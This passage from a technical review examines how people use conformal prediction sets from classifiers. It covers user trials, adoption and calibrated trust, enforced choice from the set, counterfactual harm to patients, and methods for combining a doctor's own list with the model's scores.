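For the easy damaged photographs, every display contained the true label, but people with conformal sets chose it least often. They had to find it among other labels, while people shown only the top answer could accept it.

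Conformal sets did best on the hard, damaged photographs, mostly because they contained the true label far more often than the other displays did, though they needed 30 or 91 labels on average to do so. This shows the advantage of a list that can grow when the model is uncertain, but it doesn't show that people use a conformal set better than another list that is equally likely to contain the answer.

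The trial's closest match to that comparison is the hard ordinary photographs with shorter sets. People shown these sets were right in 74.2% of cases, against 64.5% for people shown ten labels, even though the ten labels always included the true one. The 95% intervals overlap (66.5% to 81.3% and 56.4% to 71.7%), so the difference is suggestive at best. When the sets for hard ordinary photographs averaged about 51 labels, accuracy fell to 52.8%.

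Some advice also made people less accurate. On the hard damaged photographs with longer sets, people without advice were right 52.2% of the time. Seeing the top answer lowered this by 11 points and seeing the top-ten list lowered it by 22, while conformal sets barely changed it. On such photographs with shorter sets, people without advice were right only 23.6% of the time, and conformal sets nearly doubled that.

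These results probably make conformal sets look better than they are, because the researchers chose photographs to fill each group, and the sets for the damaged photographs they chose had 95% coverage. Across all 25,000 photographs in the test collection, coverage ranged from 91% for one kind of blur to 72% for another. People using such a system on damaged photographs would see wrong sets much more often than the participants did.

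### What people paid for and how they used the lists

At the end, Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay to use the same display for another 16 photographs. Participants offered an average of $1.84 for the top-ten list, $1.78 for the conformal set and $1.70 for the top answer. The displays had increased earnings by only $0.88, $0.98 and $0.86 respectively, so participants offered about twice what the displays were worth. The offers were too similar to show that participants preferred any one display.

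Participants also described their strategies. In the conformal group, 39% said they looked at the predictions first and then judged them, compared with 17% of people who saw only the top answer. In both groups, 23% said they formed their own opinion first and then checked it against the advice. This second strategy resembles the one Hullman and colleagues describe, except that theirs includes exact arithmetic, which nobody reported doing.

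Many people chose only from the answers they were shown. For damaged photographs, 48% of the conformal group did this every time, compared with 25% of the top-ten group and 3% of those who saw only the top answer. This was usually safe in this trial because the conformal sets had high coverage.

Choosing the right label from the list was harder. When people with conformal sets got a hard ordinary photograph wrong, the true label was in the set 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the top-ten group. Of the 26 people in the conformal group who said they trusted the predictions, half focused on the labels at the top, so the order of the list partly replaced the missing scores. Sorting the labels by confidence therefore gives people more information than the set alone, and a designer who does this should test the sorted list rather than an unordered one.

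### An early study with 15 people per group

The 2022 trial by Babbar and colleagues used an image classifier for 100 kinds of objects. People shown conformal sets trusted the model more and found its advice more useful than people shown its top answer, but they were no more accurate. Babbar and colleagues nevertheless claim in the abstract that sets improved the performance of the human-AI team, and later work has repeated similar claims. For instance, *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites the study as showing that advice in the form of sets can raise human accuracy, which the direct comparison with a top answer does not support.

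It also doesn't show that sets are useless. A study with 15 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation (d = 1.0), and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. Cresswell and colleagues found effects between 0.4 and 0.7 for conformal sets over top-three lists.

The same study tested a system that leaves a case to the person, without advice, when it predicts that the person will be more accurate than the model. The system shows prediction sets for the remaining cases, and these sets can be shorter because many of the difficult cases have been left to the person. Participants, 30 per group, rated these shorter sets as more useful than ordinary conformal sets.

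Cresswell and colleagues object that the images were picked by the researchers, who chose some to show cases where the model's top answer was wrong and others to show cases where handing over difficult images made the remaining sets shorter. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to images chosen this way. People also rated the system under favourable conditions, so we can't infer from their ratings how useful it would be over a normal day's cases.

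### Why the results differ

The three studies compared conformal sets with different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

| | Cresswell and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Babbar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per group | 50 | about 150 | 15 (30 in the second study) |
| Possible labels | 10 or 20 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Main alternatives to the set | no help, top three | no help, top answer, top ten | top answer |
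| Same coverage for set and alternative | nearly | no | no |
| Choice of cases | random | balanced by difficulty and set length | by hand |

The top-three lists in the first trial came without scores, so conformal sets added information about how hard each case was. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, people shown a top answer or ten labels also saw softmax scores, which were a fairly reliable measure of uncertainty for ordinary photographs. Conformal sets therefore added less information, and they showed no advantage overall. They did better with damaged photographs, where the scores were unreliable.

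The length of a set also matters, because finding the right label among 50 takes more time and patience than finding it among two. In the full collection of ordinary photographs, more than half of the sets contained one label or none. Zhang and colleagues balanced their selection, so in three of their four groups of ordinary photographs, the sets averaged at least eight labels. A random selection would have included more single-label sets, which are almost the same as a top answer, so differences between the displays would have been harder to detect.

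Judging by these trials, conformal sets are probably an improvement over showing three suggestions for every case. The trials give little reason to replace a system that shows a top answer with a reliable confidence number for ordinary cases. None of them compared a set with recalibrated probabilities for every label, which are preferable under decision theory when there are only a few labels.

The feedback in these trials was also unusually good. Participants in the first large trial saw the correct answer after every question, and those in the second could watch their earnings rise. The tasks were ones most people can do, such as recognizing a candle. A dermatologist knows far more than the average person about the labels on a list, and may use the list differently.

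### Why average adoption does not show calibrated trust

The adoption rate is the share of cases in which a person's final answer is in the set. Cresswell and colleagues found that adoption of conformal sets was close to the coverage rate shown on the screen. Adoption was 95% for photographs, 92% for emotions and 99% for names, and the coverage rates were 94%, 92% and 98%. Adoption of top-three lists was as high or higher, at 97%, 94% and 99%. The researchers suggest that varying the length of the sets may help people see when they can trust one.

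An average can't establish this. Consider three doctors who each see 100 sets, of which 90 contain the true label and 10 do not:

| | Answers taken from the 90 right sets | Answers taken from the 10 wrong sets | Average adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Doctor B | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Doctor C | 80 | 10 | 90% |

Doctors A, B and C all adopt prediction sets at a rate equal to coverage. Doctor A always recognizes a wrong set. Doctor B adopts 90% of the right sets and 90% of the wrong ones, so this doctor's trust doesn't depend on whether the set is right. Doctor C trusts wrong sets more than right ones.

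Average adoption is c × r + (1 − c) × w, where c is coverage, r is the adoption rate when the set is right, and w is the adoption rate when it is wrong. Many combinations of r and w give the same average, so a study has to report both. Calibrated trust requires r to be higher than w, and the gap between them shows how well the person distinguishes right sets from wrong ones.

We can sometimes infer a little about w, the share of wrong lists from which people chose a label, from the average adoption rate. The top-three lists for photographs had 95% coverage and 97% adoption. Even if people always chose from the list when it contained the true label, those cases would account for only 95 percentage points of adoption, and the other two would have to come from the 5% of lists that omitted it. So people chose a label from at least 40% of the wrong lists, or about 30% if we allow for rounding.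 For conformal sets in the emotion task, coverage and adoption were both about 92%, so w could be almost anything.

Babbar and colleagues report that when a set contained only wrong labels, 93% of people's answers still came from it. This is alarming if people are expected to catch the model's mistakes, but the sample was small and the researchers had chosen the images.

Adoption rates can also overstate the sets' influence, because a doctor who ignores the screen and diagnoses psoriasis counts as adopting any set that includes psoriasis. To correct for this, a researcher can calculate how often answers from the group without advice fall in the sets that the other group saw, separately for right and wrong sets. If 70% of unaided answers and 93% of aided answers fall in the wrong sets, seeing the sets accounts for about 23 of the 93 percentage points.

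A more direct method is to ask people for an answer before showing them the set and again afterwards. The researcher can then count how often people gave up a correct answer because the set left it out, and how often they corrected a wrong one because the set contained the true label. However, stating an answer first may make people reluctant to change it, so the results may not apply to an interface that shows the set immediately.

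### What experiments on confidence labels add

A confidence label is the main alternative to a prediction set, and people can misjudge it in the same two ways. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw a supposed AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers, not a real model, had written the advice in advance so that it was right for ten puzzles and wrong for ten.

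For eight puzzles, the confidence was high in a right answer or low in a wrong one, and advice improved accuracy by 20 percentage points. For seven others, the confidence was misleading, and accuracy improved by only 2 points. The remaining five had medium confidence.

The researchers measured two kinds of error, each as a ratio. Automation bias is how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice, divided by how often they kept the right answer. Conservatism bias is how often people kept a wrong answer despite right advice, divided by how often they corrected it. A ratio above 1 means that people made the error more often than they avoided it.

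| | Confidence matched the result | Confidence pointed the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The larger problem was that people mostly ignored correct advice when it came with low confidence. They might also ignore correct advice in a long prediction set if they dismiss the set because of its length.

A calibrated model with 90% confidence is wrong one time in ten, but Fregosi and colleagues count each of those mistakes as miscalibrated in their experiment. Their "calibrated" cases are the ones in which following the confidence label leads to the right choice. The gap between 20 points and 2 points therefore shows that people follow the label, but it doesn't measure how much they would gain from recalibrating a real model. The two conditions also used different puzzles, in the same order for everybody, so some of the gap could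 come from the puzzles themselves.

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2026) recalibrated a real model, a neural network that predicted rain or helped with loan decisions. People who saw the recalibrated probabilities did not trust the model noticeably more than people who saw the original ones, and both groups' decisions followed its predictions about equally closely.

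The researchers then adjusted the probabilities to allow for how people perceive them. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. One version of the theory replaces a probability p with the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.7, for example, a 90% chance counts as 78% and a 5% chance as 11%. Nizri and colleagues reversed this distortion. If people treat 90% as if it were 80%, the screen shows 90% when the calibrated probability is 80%.

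People's decisions then followed the predictions significantly more closely than with the recalibrated probabilities alone, although their stated trust didn't change. This result measures only the correlation between predictions and actions, and a person can follow a model closely and still make poor decisions. Another drawback is that the displayed probabilities are no longer accurate. A doctor who kept records would find, for example, that diagnoses marked 90% were right only 80% of the time.

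The result weakens one argument for showing people probabilities instead of sets, because accurate numbers may not change what people do. But it doesn't directly support sets either. If people give a 5% chance the weight of 11%, they may also overestimate how often a 95% set leaves out the correct answer, though the experiments did not test this.

### How to run a test

Since the results depend so much on the task and the alternative display, a designer should run a trial with the intended users. For the clinic, four groups of doctors would diagnose photographs with:

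- no advice
- the top answer and its recalibrated probability
- recalibrated probabilities for all four diagnoses
- the conformal set

If the clinic already shows doctors a fixed number of suggestions, the trial also needs a group that sees that display. All the displays should come from the same model and describe the same cases, and the designer should decide in advance whether to show the set's labels in order of confidence. The designer can calculate the accuracy of the model alone from the same photographs, without participants. Without this baseline, the designer can find that sets help doctors but miss that the model would do better by itself.

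The cases should be a random sample of those the clinic will see, with diagnoses based on tests rather than the doctors' opinions. A designer who wants more cases of rare diseases can oversample them and then weight the results back to their normal frequency. This weighting is impossible if the designer picks interesting cases by hand, because nobody knows how common such cases are.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.4 with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a trial needs about 98 people per group. The number needed per group is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², which is 392 for d = 0.2 and 63 for d = 0.5. With 50 people per group, a trial has only about a 50% chance of detecting d = 0.4, so finding no difference in a small trial is weak evidence that there is none.

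Asking each person more questions can partly make up for having fewer people. In Cresswell and colleagues' emotion task, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 8.8 points. With 50 questions and an accuracy near 60%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.9 points. Giving each person 100 questions would reduce the total standard deviation to about 7.4 points, so the same 3.7-point advantage would be an effect size of d = 0.5 instead of 0.4.

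Four groups of 98 means 392 doctors, which is more than most clinics can recruit. If each doctor uses two displays on different cases, in random order, differences in skill between doctors no longer affect the comparison. If doctors' scores with the two displays correlate at 0.5, about 50 doctors are enough to detect a difference of d = 0.4, instead of 196. Doctors may carry habits from the first display to the second, so the designer should check whether the order affected the results.

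Measuring how often doctors follow a wrong set, meaning one that omits the correct diagnosis, takes more data than measuring their accuracy. With 98% coverage, a doctor who sees 50 cases gets one wrong set on average. Adding wrong sets would improve the estimates, but coverage would then be lower than the screen says. Doctors who learn the diagnoses afterwards might notice and trust the sets less, so using more cases is safer.

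The designer should fix the main outcome before the trial starts. For the clinic, that could be the average loss from home care and referral decisions, rather than accuracy. Secondary outcomes can be adoption of right and wrong sets, time per case, and accuracy for each set length. The trial should also withhold the correct diagnosis after each case if doctors won't have it in practice.

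## Requiring the person to choose from the set

The people in these trials could answer with any label, so their accuracy depended partly on how well they judged when to choose one outside the set. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed a system that removes this decision by accepting only answers from the prediction set it shows. A doctor who sees {eczema, psoriasis, skin cancer} for patient 2 can't enter "ringworm".

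The doctor then no longer has to judge when to trust the model. The designer's task also becomes easier. Predicting accuracy under free choice requires a theory of how people answer after seeing a list that they may ignore, and the researchers found little guidance on this in existing models of choice. Under enforced choice, every set that misses the true label leads to a wrong answer, so:

accuracy = coverage × accuracy when the set contains the true label

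Suppose a doctor working alone is right for 70% of patients. With invented numbers, the trade-off might look like this:

| Error rate α | Coverage | Accuracy when the set contains the true label | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all four diagnoses) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

Shorter lists make the choice easier but miss the true label more often. In this example, accuracy is highest at α = 0.15, and aiming for 95% coverage out of habit would lower it by two percentage points. At α = 0.30, the doctor would do better alone. Because the doctor must choose from the set, accuracy can't exceed coverage, so sets with coverage of 70% or less could never help this doctor.

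### Predicting the doctor's choices

To find the best α without running a separate trial for each value, the designer needs to estimate the third column of that table. Straitouri and colleagues start from a confusion matrix, which records how often the expert, working alone, gives each answer for each true label. Suppose that for patients with psoriasis, the doctor answers psoriasis 60% of the time, eczema 30%, skin cancer 6% and ringworm 4%. They assume that removing labels leaves the ratios between the remaining ones unchanged. The chance of a right answer is then the share for the true label divided by the sum of the shares for all labels in the set.

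With {eczema, psoriasis}, the formula gives 0.60/0.90, or 67%. With {psoriasis, skin cancer}, it gives 0.60/0.66, or 91%, because the list leaves out eczema, the doctor's most common mistake. Economists call this formula a multinomial logit model, and experiments have often found people who violate its assumption about ratios. The researchers therefore also simulated experts who gained nothing from a shorter list unless it had only one label. With accurate classifiers, even these experts did better with the system, since many sets contained only the true label.

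The basic formula also treats all psoriasis patients alike. If the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for the doctor, as they were for people in the trials by Cresswell and colleagues, the doctor will do worse on long lists than the matrix predicts. An extended version of the formula distinguishes levels of difficulty.

The search is short because m calibration cases give only m possible cut-offs. For each cut-off, a program builds sets for a second group of labelled cases. It scores a case as zero if the set misses the true label, and otherwise as the chance of a right answer given by the formula. The program then picks the cut-off with the highest average score.

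The researchers prove that this choice is close to the best one, but their bound is loose: with 1,200 cases in the second group and 95% confidence, it only guarantees an accuracy within 13 percentage points of the best. In simulations the search came much closer. The bound accounts for chance variation in the sample of cases, but not for errors in the expert model. The bound also doesn't rely on the coverage guarantee, so the same search would work for other families of sets. Once the designer tunes α for accuracy, it is just a setting, and the main reason to use conformal sets is convenience.

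Straitouri and colleagues tested the system on 10,000 photographs in ten classes. About 50 people had already classified each photograph without help. They were right 94.7% of the time, and the best of three classifiers was right 96.4% of the time. With sets from that classifier, a simulated person was right 99.0% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the best top-k sets. No real person used the system, and the simulated person chose by the same formula that the search relied on, so the result shows what happens if the formula is correct.

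### Learning from one answer about many sets

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tune the cut-off while people use the system instead of using the formula. For each new case, a program picks a cut-off, shows the resulting set and records whether the person answered correctly. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, in which each try of a poor option lowers the total payoff. With 120 calibration cases there are 120 cut-offs, and trying them one by one would take a long time.

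The method saves time by inferring what a person would have answered with sets they did not see. It relies on an assumption called counterfactual monotonicity. If a person picks the true label from a set, they would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it, so if they miss the true label when it is in the set, they would also have missed it in any larger set.

Suppose patient 2 turns out to have psoriasis, and the doctor saw the list of three diagnoses. Conformal sets for one patient are nested, so there are four possible lists, apart from an empty one. A single answer settles the result for three of them:

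| List | If the doctor answered psoriasis | If the doctor answered eczema |
|---|---|---|
| eczema | wrong | wrong |
| eczema, psoriasis | right | unknown |
| eczema, psoriasis, skin cancer | right (observed) | wrong (observed) |
| all four | unknown | wrong |

The program always tries the middle one of the cut-offs that have no result yet, so each answer gives a result for at least about half of them. It needs about seven answers, instead of 120, to get one result for every cut-off. It then discards any cut-off that is clearly less accurate than another and repeats the process with the rest. The total accuracy lost during this search, compared with using the best cut-off from the start, grows with √(log m) instead of √m, where m is the number of cut-offs. The program needs the true label after each answer, so a clinic that waits for test results would probably tune the cut-off in a pilot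 study.

Nobody can check counterfactual monotonicity directly, because it compares the answers that the same person would give to the same case with different sets. It could fail if an extra label reminded a doctor to look for a telling detail. Researchers can check the weaker claim that people are more accurate on average with smaller sets, as long as the sets contain the true label. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that this held for all but the easiest images. They also shuffled right and wrong answers among the sets for every image, which removed any effect of set size. Even after this shuffling, the best-performing version of their method found a cut-off that was only 3.8% less accurate than the best cut-off.

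### Enforced choice against free choice

The researchers collected the data in the largest study of prediction sets described so far, with 2,751 people recruited online and 194,407 answers. Participants sorted 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 categories such as bear, truck and clock. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the classifier. They collected answers for every set that any cut-off could produce.

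In the strict version, people could choose only from the set, while the lenient version added an "Other" option that let them pick any category. If the set was empty, people in both versions could choose freely. People were more accurate with the strict version at every cut-off that was a serious candidate for use. The two versions became alike at the highest error rates because most sets were empty.

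The researchers explain the result by comparing two kinds of answer in the lenient version. People chose the true label when the set omitted it less often than they chose a wrong label when the set contained the true one. This doesn't quite isolate the effect of the restriction, because some of those wrong answers were other labels in the set, which the strict version also allows. It would be better to count how often people chose a label outside a set that contained the true one, but would have answered correctly if they had been required to choose from the set.

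The result is still strong evidence for tasks like this one, because the study was large and its results were consistent across cut-offs. But the participants were not specialists. They saw the same distorted photographs as the classifier and had no information they could use to recognize when a set was wrong.

### Patients who lose a correct diagnosis

When a set misses the true label, enforced choice guarantees a wrong answer, even from a doctor who would have been right alone. Take the example with 85% coverage, and suppose the doctor's unaided answers divide like this:

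| | Patients | Right alone | Right with the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set contains the true label | 85 | 62 | 78 |
| Set misses the true label | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 78 |

If the doctor keeps all 62 correct answers in the first row, 16 patients gain a correct diagnosis and 8 lose one, so average accuracy improves even though those 8 patients are worse off.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, accept this objection and try to limit the damage. They define counterfactual harm as the share of cases in which a person is right alone but would have been wrong with the system. An earlier definition started from answers that people gave with the system and asked whether they would have done better without it. Measuring harm that way means deploying the system first, whereas the new definition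 needs only records of unaided answers. (Some systems in which the person also proposes a set measure harm on the model's set instead of the final answer.)

Under counterfactual monotonicity, harm occurs only when the person is right without the set and the set misses the true label, which is 8% of cases in the example. If the designer assumes only that shorter sets help on average, some of the 62 patients might lose a correct answer while others gain one. Straitouri and colleagues show that harm then lies between two limits. The lower limit is the same 8%. The upper limit is 31%, because it adds all the cases in which the person is wrong without the set and the set contains the true label, which are the other 23 patients in the first row. A trial of the system would narrow this range. The doctor gave only 7 wrong answers in the first row when using the sets, so harm could be at most 15%.

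To keep harm below a chosen limit, the researchers use conformal risk control, a family of methods that bound an average loss. Suppose the clinic wants harm of at most 5% and has 199 past patients for whom it knows the true diagnosis and the doctor's unaided answer. For each cut-off, the designer counts the patients whom the doctor diagnosed correctly but whose set omits the correct diagnosis. The count plus 1, divided by 200, must be at most 0.05, so the designer lengthens the sets until the count is 9 or lower. If counterfactual monotonicity holds, average harm among new patients is at most 5%.

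Without that assumption, the method controls the upper limit instead. This limit also includes the cases in which the set could correct the doctor's mistake, so keeping it below 5% means that the sets can correct the doctor in fewer than 5% of cases. A useful system with a low guaranteed level of harm therefore has to rely on the version of monotonicity that nobody can test.

Straitouri and colleagues measured the trade-off between accuracy and harm on the distorted photographs, with five classifiers and 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people. They estimated harm from these answers and used the expert model to predict accuracy with the sets. Every cut-off caused some harm, unless the set listed all 16 categories. The cut-offs with the highest accuracy exceeded a 1% harm limit, so meeting that limit lowered accuracy. They found the same pattern with real answers from the study with 2,751 people.

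The method lets a clinic decide how much harm to accept, but it can't remove the harm without removing the restriction. Like the coverage guarantee, the harm limit treats all mistakes as equally serious and could hide harm concentrated in one group of patients.

### When the best list is not a conformal set

With the scores described earlier, a conformal set always adds labels in the order the model ranks them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that the most helpful set may skip some labels and include lower-ranked ones, because it also depends on which labels the person confuses.

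Suppose the doctor can't tell eczema from psoriasis in photographs and guesses between them, but always recognizes skin cancer and ringworm. If patient 2's scores are calibrated, a doctor choosing from the full list is right in 0.225 + 0.15 + 0.21 + 0.04 = 62.5% of such cases, and less often with the shorter conformal sets. Removing only psoriasis raises accuracy to 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.04 = 70%, because the doctor no longer has to guess. No conformal set can drop psoriasis and keep skin cancer, because psoriasis ranks higher.

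Overall accuracy improves, but all the harm falls on patients with psoriasis. With the full list, the doctor would have guessed right for half of them, but now gets all of them wrong. That is a counterfactual harm of 15%, so a designer who wants to limit harm might reject the more accurate list.

De Toni and colleagues give an example in which the best list leaves out the most likely label. Three labels have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. When the first is correct, the expert guesses at random. When the second or third is correct, the expert gives the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise chooses the first. A list of only the second and third labels gives an accuracy of 0.60. The best conformal set contains all three and gives an accuracy of 0.49.

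Finding the best list is simple with four diagnoses because there are only 15 possible lists to compare, but with 50 labels there are about a million billion. The researchers prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no fast method can solve every instance unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. In the proof, they represent the labels as points in a network and link two labels if the expert never confuses them. Finding the best list then includes finding a large group of points that are all linked to one another, a problem known to be hard. They also prove that no fast method can guarantee coming within a fixed factor of the best accuracy, for any factor smaller than the number of labels.

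These results concern the worst case, but a simple greedy algorithm did well in practice. In round k, it builds a list from the model's top k labels by repeatedly adding the label that most improves the estimated accuracy, or reduces it least, until it has added all k. After the last round, it returns the list with the highest estimated accuracy from any step. Each round ends with the full top-k list, and every nonempty conformal set is one of these lists. The returned list therefore has at least as high an estimated accuracy as any conformal set.

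For patient 2, the algorithm adds eczema, skin cancer and ringworm before psoriasis, so it finds the list with an accuracy of 70%. But it can't find the best list in the three-label example, because that list leaves out the model's top answer. The algorithm always adds the top answer first, since a one-label list is right exactly as often as its label. In that example, it returns all three labels, with an accuracy of 0.49.

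De Toni and colleagues tested the algorithm on the distorted photographs, using a simulated person based on real people's confusion matrices. The algorithm did as well as a search through every possible list.

| Distortion | Person alone | Classifier alone | Best conformal sets | Greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Second | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
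| Third | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| Highest | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement over the person alone comes from restricting the choice, and greedy sets add at most 1.4 points. They added more on artificial data when the simulated expert was weak. When the classifier was right 90% of the time and the expert 45%, accuracy rose from 89.6% with the best conformal sets to 93.6% with greedy sets.

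The comparison favours conformal sets in one respect, because the researchers chose the best α for them using the test results. But the greedy algorithm had an exact description of how the simulated person would choose, which no designer has for a real doctor. Greedy sets also lack a coverage guarantee. A gain of about one point doesn't seem to justify giving up that guarantee unless a trial with real users shows a larger benefit.

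### Several experts, and choices between treatments

A clinic may have several doctors who can look at the same photograph. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) uses the prediction set to decide whose answers to count. Each expert first gives an answer without seeing the set, and the program drops everyone whose answer is outside it. The program then uses the confusion matrices to calculate how strongly the remaining answers support each label in the set. It picks the best-supported label as a provisional answer and keeps the experts whose support for it is above 0.5. These experts then choose from the set, usually by majority vote.

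The program measures combined support by multiplying the experts' odds. If the support for a label from three doctors' answers is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the odds are 4, 1.5 and 0.67. Their product is 4 with all three doctors and 6 without the third, so the program leaves the third doctor out. This assumes that the doctors make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they trained together or the photograph is blurred.

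In simulations based on real people's answers, this method was more accurate than using a random group of experts or the group that agreed with the majority. But if the true label is missing from the set, the method discards every expert who named it, and those are the people who might notice that the set is wrong. Paat and Shen's theoretical argument for using conformal sets with several experts doesn't address this problem, because it assumes an error rate of zero.

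The work so far restricts which label a person can choose, but a doctor must often choose a treatment. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) studies decisions in which the action affects the outcome. Each treatment has its own possible outcome, and the doctor observes only the outcome of the treatment the patient received, which a list of possible diagnoses can't represent. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) starts from a set of possible outcomes and looks for the action with the lowest expected loss in the worst case that the set's coverage allows. It derives its ideal rule by assuming coverage for every individual case, which no useful method can guarantee without further assumptions, and then applies the rule to ordinary sets. In both papers, the set informs the choice of action instead of limiting which labels a person may give.

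### When the doctor knows more than the model

Doctors who must choose from the set can use private information to choose between the listed labels, but not to reject the list. In the version of patient 2 whose child has ringworm, the doctor couldn't enter ringworm even if a skin scraping confirmed it, because the set was based on the photograph alone and doesn't include it.

Free choice is more accurate than enforced choice if people gain more correct answers by leaving wrong sets than they lose by leaving right ones. Suppose coverage is 85%, so the sets miss the true diagnosis for 15 of every 100 patients. If doctors who may leave the set diagnose 6 of those 15 correctly, but leave a right set and misdiagnose 4 patients whom they would otherwise have diagnosed correctly, free choice gains two correct diagnoses per 100 patients. If they diagnose only one of the 15 correctly, enforced choice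 is better by three. Participants in the large study had little chance of finding the right answer when the set missed it, because they were given only the classifier's input. A doctor who has examined the patient may do much better, but we can't tell from the study by how much.

Requiring a choice from the set is easier to defend for workers who label large numbers of photographs, because they rarely have information the model lacks and somebody can correct their mistakes later. It is harder to defend when the person has to answer for the result. For example, the system can make a doctor sign a diagnosis they believe is wrong, even though the clinic holds them responsible for it. Higher average accuracy doesn't resolve this, because the doctor is responsible for each patient and may have good evidence that the set for a particular patient is wrong.

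In their original proposal, Straitouri and colleagues compare the restriction to aircraft systems that limit what pilots can do, and accept that experts may need to switch it off in extreme circumstances. Allowing overrides brings back part of the original problem, because accuracy again depends on when people use them. A clinic could discourage careless overrides by requiring a written reason or a second doctor's agreement. None of the experiments described here tested such a rule, but a clinic could test it with little extra work. The override form could also ask for the best answer within the set, so that the clinic could compare both answers with the later test result and count how many patients the overrides helped or harmed.

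## Combining a set from the person with the model's scores

In the systems described so far, the model produces a list and the person responds to it. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, an earlier paper by Noorani and Kiyani with George Pappas and Hamed Hassani, reverses the order. The doctor first lists the diagnoses that seem plausible, which form the human set H(x). The system then uses the model's scores to remove some diagnoses and add others, and returns a combined set C(x). This lets a doctor who has information the model lacks use it when making the initial list, instead of only when responding to a finished one.

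### Two targets and one goal

The designer chooses two numbers, ε and δ, and requires that

P(Y ∉ C(X) | Y ∈ H(X)) ≤ ε

P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y ∉ H(X)) ≥ 1 − δ

The first line limits counterfactual harm, here meaning that the doctor's list contained the true label and the system removed it. The second sets a minimum for the recovery rate, the share of the doctor's misses in which the combined set contains the true label. The researchers call this complementarity. A list of all four diagnoses would meet both targets, so the researchers look for the rule that meets both with the fewest labels on average. They call this problem Human-AI Collaboration Optimization (HACO).

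This measure of harm differs from the one used for enforced choice, which counts wrong final answers as a share of all cases. If the doctor's lists contain the true label for 80 of 100 patients, ε = 5% lets the system remove it for up to 4 of those 80. Adding a wrong label never counts as harm, even though a doctor who correctly writes only "skin cancer" and gets back {eczema, skin cancer} may then choose eczema.

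### Why two cut-offs are enough

The researchers prove that the best rule uses two probability cut-offs. It keeps a label the doctor named if the label's probability reaches the first cut-off, and adds a label the doctor left out if its probability reaches the second.

We can see why by comparing each label's benefit with the 1 it adds to the length of the set. A label the doctor named can only help with the first target, because it can be the true label only if the doctor's list was right, and a label the doctor left out can only help with the second. Suppose that keeping a true label the doctor named counts as much as shortening the set by λ₁ labels, and recovering one the doctor missed counts as much as shortening it by λ₂. A named label with probability p then has an expected benefit of λ₁p, so it belongs in the set when λ₁p is at least 1, or p ≥ 1/λ₁. For other labels, the condition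 is p ≥ 1/λ₂. The proof finds the values of λ₁ and λ₂ at which the sets just meet the two targets.

In terms of the nonconformity score s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x), the rule is

C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ b if y ∈ H(x), and s(x, y) ≤ a if y ∉ H(x)}

where b = 1 − 1/λ₁ and a = 1 − 1/λ₂. If the doctor always lists every label or never lists any, only one cut-off applies and the rule becomes ordinary conformal prediction.

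Take patient 2 again, and suppose the doctor writes {skin cancer, ringworm}. The system keeps named labels with a probability of at least 0.05 and adds others at 0.40 or more:

| | Model's probability | Named by the doctor | Probability needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 0.45 | no | 0.40 | added |
| Psoriasis | 0.30 | no | 0.40 | left out |
| Skin cancer | 0.21 | yes | 0.05 | kept |
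| Ringworm | 0.04 | yes | 0.05 | removed |

The combined set is {eczema, skin cancer}. The single cut-off of 0.20 gave {eczema, psoriasis, skin cancer}, so using the doctor's list removed psoriasis, even though the model ranks it above skin cancer. With these cut-offs, λ₁ is 20 and λ₂ is 2.5, so keeping a correct diagnosis from the doctor's list justifies eight times as much extra set length as adding one the doctor missed.

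Removing ringworm may be a mistake if the doctor named it because the patient's child has it. The doctor's reason for naming a label doesn't affect the result.

### The cut-offs as degrees of trust

The first cut-off is the minimum support from the model that a label needs to enter the set when the doctor has named it, so a low value gives a lot of weight to the doctor's suggestions. The second is the minimum for a label the doctor has left out, and a high value gives a lot of weight to the doctor's omissions. For patient 2, naming a diagnosis has the same effect as multiplying the model's probability for it by eight.

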